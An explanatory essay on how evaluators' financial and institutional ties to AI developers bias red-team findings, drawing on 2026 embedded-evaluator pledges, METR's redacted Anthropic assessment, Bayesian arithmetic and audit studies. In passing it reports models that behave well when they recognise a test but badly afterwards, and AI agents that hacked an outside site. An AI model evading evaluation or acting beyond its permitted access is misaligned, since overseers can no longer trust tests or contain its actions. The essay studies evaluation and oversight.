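# How an evaluator's incentives toward an AI developer bias red-team findings

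## Who tests AI systems, and on what terms

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before AI did. In AI, a tester tries to get a model to do things its developer has promised it will not do, such as explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen or break into a computer without permission. Companies use the tester's written findings to decide whether to release a model, and customers and governments use them to decide whether to trust it.

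An evaluator is any person or organization that tests an AI system or reviews evidence about it. Nearly every evaluator has some relationship with the developer, the company whose system is being tested. Some work for the developer. Others sell a competing product, answer to a government that wants the industry to grow, or need the developer's permission to access the model. An incentive bias is a change in what evaluators find or report that comes from such a relationship rather than from a difference in skill or access.

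An evaluator's incentives can bias red teaming more easily than benchmarks, the other common way of testing AI. A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so two people with opposite interests who run the same one on the same model should get nearly the same score. Some variation remains because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns, results can change with small differences in prompt wording or in settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Incentives can also affect how someone writes the test in the first place. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper on the Oxford Martin School's site, notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred, and lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties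 when companies assess their own models.

A red teamer chooses where to look, how to attack, and when to stop. Suppose two equally able testers each get ten days with a model. One spends them on direct requests for weapons recipes, which the model refuses, and files a clean report, meaning one that lists no serious failures. The other spends them on long conversations that gradually wear down the model's refusals, and files an adverse finding, meaning a report that the model has a failure. Neither report is false. Frontier Model Forum describes both lines of attack and observes that safeguards that block direct requests may fail against indirect ones. It also acknowledges that outcomes "depend heavily on tester skill, creativity, and comprehensiveness", and that expert teams can miss things. So a clean report may mean either that the model is safe or that the tester had little reason to keep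 going.

### The people who do the testing

AI developers do much of the testing themselves. Their staff know the model better than any outsider and can watch it from the start of training, but they also depend on the company for their pay and often own shares in it. Developers also hire contractors, from small red-teaming firms to the consultancy Accenture, which became a partner of the AI company Anthropic in September 2026.

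A few nonprofits work without a fee. The best known, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), needs access from developers rather than money. Rival developers occasionally test each other's models, and they have both the skill to do it well and a commercial reason to find fault. Academics can study any model that is open to the public. They are rewarded for publishing, and a striking failure makes a better paper than a clean result. Bounty hunters are freelancers paid for each valid flaw they submit. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded and answer to ministers who have their own plans for AI.

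The study that comes closest to a full count of who tests AI systems is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 edition of ICML, a machine-learning conference. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks at release, and traces each evaluation in them to the organization behind it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal to the developers. Outside organizations accounted for the other 166 or so, a little over two per card. The same outside organizations recur from one developer to the next, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Outside evaluators' funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the paper reports that it is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

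The map shows only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably understates how closely the two are connected. Even voluntary disclosures can be incomplete. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, lists its work for OpenAI, including development of the FrontierMath benchmark, and for Google DeepMind on its *support us* page, but says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

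Another limit is that developers write the system cards, so the 519 excludes any outside test a developer chose not to cite. Counting citations also gives an afternoon's work the same weight as three months' work. The 68% therefore describes what developers cite, which may differ a good deal from how they divide the effort. A funding tie is a reason to check whether anybody softened a finding, but it doesn't prove that anybody did.

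### The pledges of autumn 2026

AI developers have usually had outside reviewers test finished models shortly before release, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the technology site TechCrunch. This works less well as models get better at recognising tests, because a model may behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The record of a model's training may still show signs of trouble that the finished model hides. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told TechCrunch that the public relies entirely on the companies to examine that record and report truthfully what they find, and that recent incidents suggested they would do neither by default.

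In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic had reported incidents of its own. On September 12, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the company's chief executive proposed as a remedy that every leading AI company take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work permanently inside the developer with access close to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic immediately committed itself to this without waiting for others. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and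 could publish without the company controlling what their reports conclude or how they are worded.

Amodei's essay compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is generous, because bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, whereas embedded evaluators need the company's permission.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching commitment within days. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that both executives said they would welcome outside evaluators. Neither company would tell TechCrunch which evaluators would come, how many, when, what they would see, or what they could make public. According to Сизов, evaluators told TechCrunch that those details would determine whether they were watchdogs or suppliers working on the companies' terms.

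The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on September 18, 2026, is an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under its conditions, no AI company may own or govern the evaluator, and no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control. The company may remove material before publication only for a limited time and only to protect certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. The signatories also asked for protection against retaliation, including funding that an evaluator can count on after an unflattering report. Many of them run or work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the outcome, but the list still shows what people in the field think can go wrong.

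Eleven days later the White House produced an agreement of its own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. It runs to two pages and describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
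- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The third layer matters most for bias, and it leaves much open. An external auditor can check a company's controls without attacking the model, and the accord provides for the auditor's report to go to a committee of the company's own board.

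Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht (2026) cites in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea went back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. By November, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed legislation instead of relying on promises, with embedded evaluators as one of its five elements (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

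### One engagement from start to finish

METR's work at Anthropic in October 2026 is the best-documented case under the new pledges. METR set out to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is not red teaming in the narrow sense. But the work went through the same stages as a red-team engagement, and someone had to make a decision at each stage.

First, the developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and mentions early talks with several others. Anthropic said that evaluators should have expertise and independence, and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the company could judge from experience how METR worked and wrote. Any developer that picks a familiar evaluator has this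 advantage, whether or not it uses it.

The developer and the evaluator negotiate terms from unequal positions, because the developer owns the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. In METR's case, the two central terms concerned publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic kept a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from a report before publication.

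The developer decides how much access testers get. In ordinary engagements, that access can be narrow. Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", under confidentiality agreements, and has the developer choose the timing and depth of the work. Testers learn how well the model's normal safeguards hold if they receive it with those safeguards, and what it could do without them if they receive a version with limited safety training. Anthropic gave METR much more than the minimum. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

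Evaluators have the most freedom during the testing itself, though how much depends on the job. Some developers ask an outside evaluator only to re-run the developer's own tests and confirm the results, which leaves the evaluator few choices. In open-ended or adversarial work, the evaluator picks the methods but can investigate a suspicion only as far as its access allows. An embedded team that needs another document or an interview has to get it from the company.

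The draft then goes to the developer, whose right to redact also gives it a chance to read the findings early, correct errors and dispute the findings. The evaluator decides how to respond. Formally, METR has editorial control and Anthropic has the right to redact, but these powers are harder to separate in practice because redacting the evidence for a conclusion makes it less persuasive.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, since competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research, and nothing in METR's account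 suggests that Anthropic cut material because it was unflattering. Outside readers cannot check this, however. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion is most useful for evidence of that kind, but outsiders cannot form one without seeing it.

The last decision is whether to publish anything. METR published on November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. It had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked that right, readers could have assumed the published evidence was complete. When a contract leaves publication to the developer, the findings may be reduced to a paragraph in a system card or never be published, and the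 public may not learn that the test took place.

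## What incentive bias is, and how it changes what a report means

Incentive bias is a systematic difference in findings caused by what the evaluator stands to gain or lose, with the system, the evaluator's skill and the level of access held fixed. If one tester could examine the same model a hundred times with a stake in the result and a hundred times without one, incentive bias would be any difference between the two sets of reports beyond what chance would explain. Nobody can run this comparison in practice. A single report isn't enough to identify the bias, because even good testers sometimes miss failures, and a missed failure looks the same whatever caused it.

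Money is the most familiar stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. It also treats a client's fees as a problem once they could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence. Other stakes don't appear in financial records. Researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. A rival company also has a stake, which gives it an incentive to report bad results. All of these are conflicts of interest, which are part of an evaluator's situation and distinct from bias, the effect they can have on the findings.

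### Other reasons for missing a failure

A weak tester misses failures no matter who is paying. If the same tester would also miss those failures when working for the developer's competitor, the cause is a lack of skill, and more pay or independence would not improve the results.

Limited access is harder to separate from bias. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research finding that black-box access, where a tester can only send prompts and read answers, is too little for many rigorous audits. If an evaluator misses something for that reason, a disinterested evaluator with the same access would have missed it too. But if the evaluator could have asked for the training records and didn't, so as not to annoy a company whose goodwill it needs, then its incentives limited its access, and the missing finding is a case of incentive bias.

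Evaluators also do different jobs. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues in a LessWrong post on third-party risk assessment that producing new facts about a model takes very different skills from judging its overall risk on existing evidence, and doubts that the people who try to break into a company's computers need to work at the organization that writes the overall assessment. So two honest reports on one model may have almost nothing in common. A biosecurity group that reports only on biology is not hiding problems with hacking, but a developer that invites only biologists because it expects those problems may be hiding them.

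An evaluator commits fraud by stating something they know to be false. Fraud to please a client is the crudest form of incentive bias, and rules against lying already cover it. Most of the bias described below involves no false statements.

### The sincere evaluator

The definition is hard to apply to an evaluator who honestly believes in lenient methods and whom the developer picked for that reason. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a medical case of this kind that ended badly. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could sometimes make the heartbeat worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the irregular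 beats stopped, which took days or weeks instead of years and made the drugs look good.

Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats, and those researchers' method became the standard. A randomized trial published in 1989 showed that the drugs greatly raised patients' odds of dying. Holman and Bruner cite one estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

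Morganroth held the same views before the companies became involved and would have reached the same findings without their money, so by the comparison above there was no incentive bias in that work. Yet the companies' money plainly influenced what the field as a whole concluded. The comparison should therefore cover the appointment as well as the work, by asking what the findings would have been if someone with nothing at stake had filled the post. The case then counts as incentive bias, even though the evaluator did nothing wrong. A code of ethics can't remedy this kind of bias, because the evaluator is already behaving ethically.

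An evaluator paid by the developer might also exaggerate small problems to prove its independence. This is also incentive bias, because the evaluator has a stake in its own reputation, even though the effect works against its client.

### Where the bias gets in

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. They work for organizations with an interest in independent evaluation, so they have their own stake, but their list fairly closely matches the stages of METR's engagement at Anthropic. Incentives can affect each stage. The clearest examples mostly come from medicine, courtrooms and finance, since few people have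 studied these stages in AI.

Incentive bias can act first on the choice of evaluator, and a company can revisit that choice after hiring one. The cardiologist Robert Winkle took industry money until he noticed that the companies' drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously. The companies then cancelled his contracts, so they didn't need to argue with him or ask for a different result.

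Evaluators' own views can also affect which clients they accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty and asked whose capital cases they would take. Eighteen would work for the defense, or for the defense and the court, but not for the prosecution. Their support for the death penalty averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale, against 3.3 among the 140 who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defense. The effect was modest, since about two-thirds would accept any client, and the survey measured willingness to take cases rather than findings. Something similar could easily happen in AI, where a tester who thinks a company is reckless may not want to work with it.

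Once hired, an evaluator has to choose the tests, and incentives can bias that choice. Morganroth's heartbeat counts may have been accurate, but counting heartbeats was cheaper and more favorable to the drugs than measuring whether patients lived. At a conference that the manufacturers convened on how regulators should judge such drugs, a speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". A red teamer who tries only direct requests makes a similar choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the risk of legal liability, real or perceived, can also lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

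Effort is harder to observe. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives an example of how testing can stop short. American rules require mattress makers to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to continue longer or find out whether the smoke is toxic. A manufacturer who would rather not know can stop after 30 minutes and still comply. Red teaming usually has no set stopping point. A tester who has found nothing decides whether to try something new, and one who expects a long argument with the client over each failure has less reason to try.

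The evaluator next decides what counts as a failure. Suppose a model gives a half-right, half-useless answer about a pathogen. Whether that counts depends on a threshold, and there is good experimental evidence that people's thresholds shift depending on who hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defense had. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gap puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defense experts.

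The files were the same and the experts had similar training, so their beliefs about who was paying them caused the difference in scores. This evidence comes from courtrooms, where two sides openly oppose each other, and the bias may be weaker when an evaluator has a single client and no opponent. On the other hand, the effect was clearer on the less standardized of the two scoring tools, and red teamers often have no scoring tool.

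Two evaluators can also agree on the verdict and still write different reports. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and randomly told them they were working for the defense, for the side supporting the prosecution, or for the court. The groups' ratings of how credible the child's statement was did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence that the assigned role doesn't affect ratings, because the researchers had planned for at least 206 participants and couldn't find enough qualified people. But those on the defense side put more emphasis on the evidence against the statement than those on the prosecution side. Readers of red-team reports should worry about this difference in emphasis, because "the model sometimes gave partial information"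 and "the model gave usable instructions in one attempt out of five" can describe the same test results.

Publication is the last stage at which bias can enter. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp model companies that sell securities, collect several credit ratings and publish only the best. The published ratings are inflated even though every rating agency in the model is unbiased. The inflation gets worse as the securities get more complex, because the ratings then differ more and companies gain more by choosing among them. Red-team reports also vary a lot with the tester, so a developer that commissions several and quotes one can choose among very different results. Redactions, such as those Anthropic made to METR's evidence, also happen at this stage, whatever their motive.

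### Why nobody has to lie

In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie says that people talk about hired guns, "but nobody thinks they're the hired gun". In surveys, forensic evaluators see bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, and they name willpower and introspection as possible remedies, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*. These remedies are unpromising, because introspection can only correct a bias that the evaluator notices.

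Otzipka and Volbert list some ways the bias could arise unnoticed. Working for one side makes experts feel part of a team. They may also develop tunnel vision, noticing the evidence that suits the client more than the rest. And many depend on the client for income, which makes it less attractive to challenge the client's position. Only the last of these involves money, so an unpaid evaluator who has spent months among friendly colleagues at a developer could still be subject to the other two.

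Scientists who work for industry often find suspicion of their research insulting. Holman and Bruner quote three who call it "completely irrational", since people in companies, universities and government come from the same schools and have the same training and morals. That is a fair point about individuals, but it doesn't rule out bias, and Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation to show why.

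The simulation has 20 researchers choosing between giving a drug and giving nothing. Giving nothing is better, with a 50% success rate against 45% for the drug. Each researcher keeps using whichever option looks better so far and learns from colleagues' results, and money doesn't influence anyone's beliefs directly. They measure success in slightly different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. A company then funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. The funding lets these researchers run more trials, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of whoever is most productive.

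In the simulation, even small amounts of funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger amounts made it less likely still. When all the researchers measured success in the same way, the company had nothing to select and the effect disappeared. The simulation shows that a field of entirely honest people can go wrong in this way, but not how often this happens in real life. The effect depends on researchers using a wide variety of methods, as red teamers do.

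### How far to believe a report

Readers can allow for a bias if they have some idea of its size. The simplest way to see how is to suppose that a system either has a certain serious failure or does not, and that a report either says so or comes back clean. Four numbers then determine what a report means:

- the prior p, the chance that the failure is present, as the reader judged it before seeing any report
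- the detection rate d, the chance that the evaluator finds a failure that is present
- the reporting rate r, the chance that a failure, once found, reaches the intended reader
- the false-alarm rate f, the chance that the evaluator reports a failure when there is none

A flawed system produces an adverse finding only if the evaluator both finds the failure and reports it, which has probability dr. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

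P(failure, after a clean report) = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(failure, after an adverse finding) = pdr / [pdr + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 300 of a thousand systems have the failure, so p is 0.3. A neutral evaluator finds 80% of failures, reports every failure they find, and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. They will correctly flag 240 of the 300 flawed systems and miss 60. They will also wrongly flag 35 of the 700 sound systems and pass 665. Of the 725 clean reports, 60 are on flawed systems, so the chance of a failure after a clean report is about 8%. Of the 275 adverse findings, 240 are correct, or 87%.

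A friendly evaluator might search less hard, report only 70% of the problems it finds, and almost never report one that doesn't exist. A hostile evaluator, perhaps a competitor, might find nearly every problem but also report many that don't exist.

| Evaluator | d | r | f | Adverse findings per 1,000 systems | Chance of failure after a clean report | Chance of failure after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
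| Neutral | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 275 | 8% | 87% |
| Friendly | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 133 | 20% | 95% |
| Hostile | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 495 | 3% | 58% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any real evaluator, so the 20% is not an estimate of the risk that a real friendly report is wrong. A different prior would change all the percentages. If only 5% of systems had the failure, for instance, a hostile evaluator's adverse finding would be right about one time in seven. The ranking of the three evaluators would not change at any prior between zero and one, because it depends only on d, r and f.

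The main lesson of the ranking is that findings against the evaluator's interest deserve more weight. Readers should be surer of a failure reported by a friendly evaluator than of one reported by a neutral evaluator, and more reassured by a clean report from a hostile evaluator than by one from a neutral evaluator. Clean reports from friendly evaluators and adverse reports from hostile ones deserve the least weight, though they are the findings people are most likely to advertise.

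A friendly evaluator's adverse finding is convincing only because friendliness has made false alarms rare. If friendliness has merely made the evaluator lazy, so that d and r fall as in the table while f stays at 0.05, an adverse finding is right only 78% of the time, less often than a neutral evaluator's. The weight of an adverse finding depends on the ratio of dr to f, which is how much likelier the finding is when the failure exists than when it doesn't. The ratio is 42 for the friendly evaluator in the table, 16 for the neutral one and about 3 for the hostile one. The finding also has to go against the evaluator's interest. A consultant who puts two trivial complaints into every report to look tough doesn't meet that condition.

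A neutral evaluator is still the better one to hire, because it flags 240 of the 300 flawed systems, while the friendly one flags 126. A reader who knows the evaluator is friendly won't be misled by a clean report, but will learn less from it, since it lowers the estimated chance of a flaw only from 30% to 20%. A reader who doesn't know will treat the report as neutral and put the chance at 8%.

Another difficulty is that d and r appear in the formulas only as a product. An evaluator who finds 60% of failures and reports 70% of those reports 42% of all failures, the same share as one who finds 42% and reports them all. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the reports whether an evaluator missed failures or withheld them. A contract that guarantees the right to publish can raise r, but it doesn't raise d for an evaluator who stopped looking early.

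The arithmetic also gives a rough estimate of the effect of shopping for reports. Suppose a developer hires three neutral evaluators, each with the rates in the table, and publishes a clean report if it gets at least one. If the evaluators' misses are independent, the developer of a flawed system will get at least one clean report 49% of the time. A reader who sees only that report, and doesn't know about the other evaluations, will put the chance of a failure at 8%. The correct figure is 17%, about double, even though all three evaluators were competent and honest.

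### When silence counts as bad news

Economists argue that people should assume the worst when a company says nothing about its product, and that a company that knows this will tell them everything. This argument seems to make much of the worry about incentive bias unnecessary.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why sellers disclose quality even when no law requires it. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller may not lie about the number, and buyers know that the seller has counted. If a box is labeled "at least six", it must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label must be empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. Buyers therefore pay only for the fewest apples consistent with the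 label, so the seller's best move is to print the true number.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a "persuasion game", in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. If the same held for AI, a developer would gain nothing by withholding a red-team report, because everyone would assume it was terrible.

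Both results require the buyer to know what the seller has information about. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom says that the buyer in the model can, in effect, verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also suggests a way to model a salesman whose stock of data the buyer can't check, but doesn't explore it.

Golding (1982) examined a version of that problem in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. In the paper, firms test their products, but some tests are inconclusive. A firm with a bad result can pretend to have no result, since it "can always maintain that it never performed the test". Buyers pay less for a product of unknown quality, but they can't treat it as the worst possible product, because some sellers really don't know its quality. Firms with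 good results therefore publish them, while firms with bad results withhold them and look like firms that have none.

Inconclusive tests give firms cover to hide bad results. By Golding's equations, if quality is spread evenly from worst to best, buyers don't mind risk, and a share u of tests is inconclusive, firms conceal every result in the bottom √u/(1 + √u) of the range. If no tests are inconclusive, firms hide nothing, which is Grossman's result. If one test in a hundred is inconclusive, they hide the worst 9%, and if one in four is, they hide the worst third.

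The same thing happens with red-team reports. Suppose a developer uses the neutral evaluator from the table and publishes only clean reports. If readers know that a test took place, silence can only mean an adverse finding, and they should put the chance of a failure at 87%. If they know only that developers test half of their systems, and that the choice is unrelated to which systems are flawed, silence should leave their estimate at 42%. If developers test one system in ten, silence should raise the estimate only from 30% to 32%, so withholding a bad report does almost no harm to the developer.

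Real readers may be less suspicious than that. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they accurately predicted what receivers would do. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes, which people who read system cards seldom get.

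Polinsky and Shavell found that requiring companies to publish every test result gives them less reason to look for bad news. For any given set of results, mandatory disclosure is better because the information is useful to consumers. But companies test more under voluntary disclosure, because they can keep unfavourable results quiet, and consumers then hear more of the good news. Either rule can therefore be better overall. A regulator could solve this problem by also dictating how much companies test, but Polinsky and Shavell think regulators know too little to do that well.

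An outside rater could adopt the skepticism that Grossman and Milgrom recommend and mark a company down for whatever it doesn't disclose. According to Buck, AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the scores less credible. A rater could avoid that complaint by making a best guess about what a company hasn't disclosed, but then any company doing worse than the rater would guess is better off saying nothing.

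## What payment by the evaluated party does in other trades

Critics of auditors and rating agencies have long argued that evaluators go easy on the companies that pay them. The argument has four premises:

1. The evaluated company chooses the evaluator and pays for the work.
2. Evaluators want repeat business.
3. Lenient findings are more likely to win it.
4. Readers can't tell a lenient report from an accurate one.

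If all four conditions hold, accurate evaluators lose clients to lenient ones, and readers keep trusting the reports. People raise similar worries about drug trials and about journals that let authors suggest their own reviewers. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, courtrooms and bond ratings, and none of it concerns AI.

The first premise holds in nearly every audit market. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every such market that they know of. American law requires listed companies to pay an independent firm to audit their accounts.

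Accounting firms want to keep their clients. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "low-balling", in which a firm offers a cheap audit to build a relationship that will pay off later. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, so a firm that upset an audit client could lose much more than the audit fee.

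It is harder to show that leniency wins business. Moore and colleagues cite research finding that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but a company in trouble may have other reasons to change. *Do rating agencies benefit* tests the idea more cleanly in the bond market. When the rating agencies Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their ratings, their clients got better ratings and could borrow more cheaply, and both agencies gained fees and market share. This shows that higher ratings were rewarded, but not that agencies shade their findings to get the reward. Moore and colleagues conceded in 2006 that the evidence of such shading in auditing was only indirect.

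### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and files a report with the state regulator. The regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

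Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a trial on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

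- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

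Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the standard system. The auditors at those plants didn't know that anyone might check their work, and the results had no effect on their pay. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under each system.

| | Standard system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
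| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess reports of compliance | 29% of readings | 5% of readings |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Auditors under the standard system also seem to have made up readings that would pass without attracting attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit, but only 19% of readings from the repeat checks did.

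These figures also give a rough value for dr, the share of failures that an evaluator both finds and reports. Under the standard system, about 44% of readings should have shown a violation and about 15% did, so roughly a third of violations reached the regulator. Under the reformed system, about six in seven violations did. This calculation assumes that auditors reported no false violations. It also doesn't distinguish auditors who never took a sample from those who took one and changed the number.

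Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the reformed plants than at the others. That is close to the comparison that defines incentive bias, but the two groups of plants may have differed in their true pollution. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this using the smaller set of plants with repeat checks. The adjusted within-firm estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

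About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the standard system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The evidence that auditors reported more honestly is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how far pollution fell. Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but call these numbers far from definitive.

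The trial tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, a higher fee, repeat checks or accuracy bonuses. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks. And if fees stayed below the cost of an audit, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to do the work.

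Two findings from outside the randomized comparison suggest that the checking mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors who had recently had their work checked also became more accurate at plants under the standard system, perhaps because they realized that someone might check their work there too.

So the trial doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough, and it only partly supports proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluators. Repeat checks are also easier in Gujarat than in red-teaming, because a second team can sample the same chimney and expect a similar number. A second red team would try different attacks, and finding something new wouldn't prove that the first team had been careless.

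### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Many of the Gujarat auditors made numbers up, so the trial is weaker evidence about honest experts who have to use judgment. Better evidence comes from Murrie's experiment, in which forensic experts tended to give risk scores that favored whichever side they thought had hired them.

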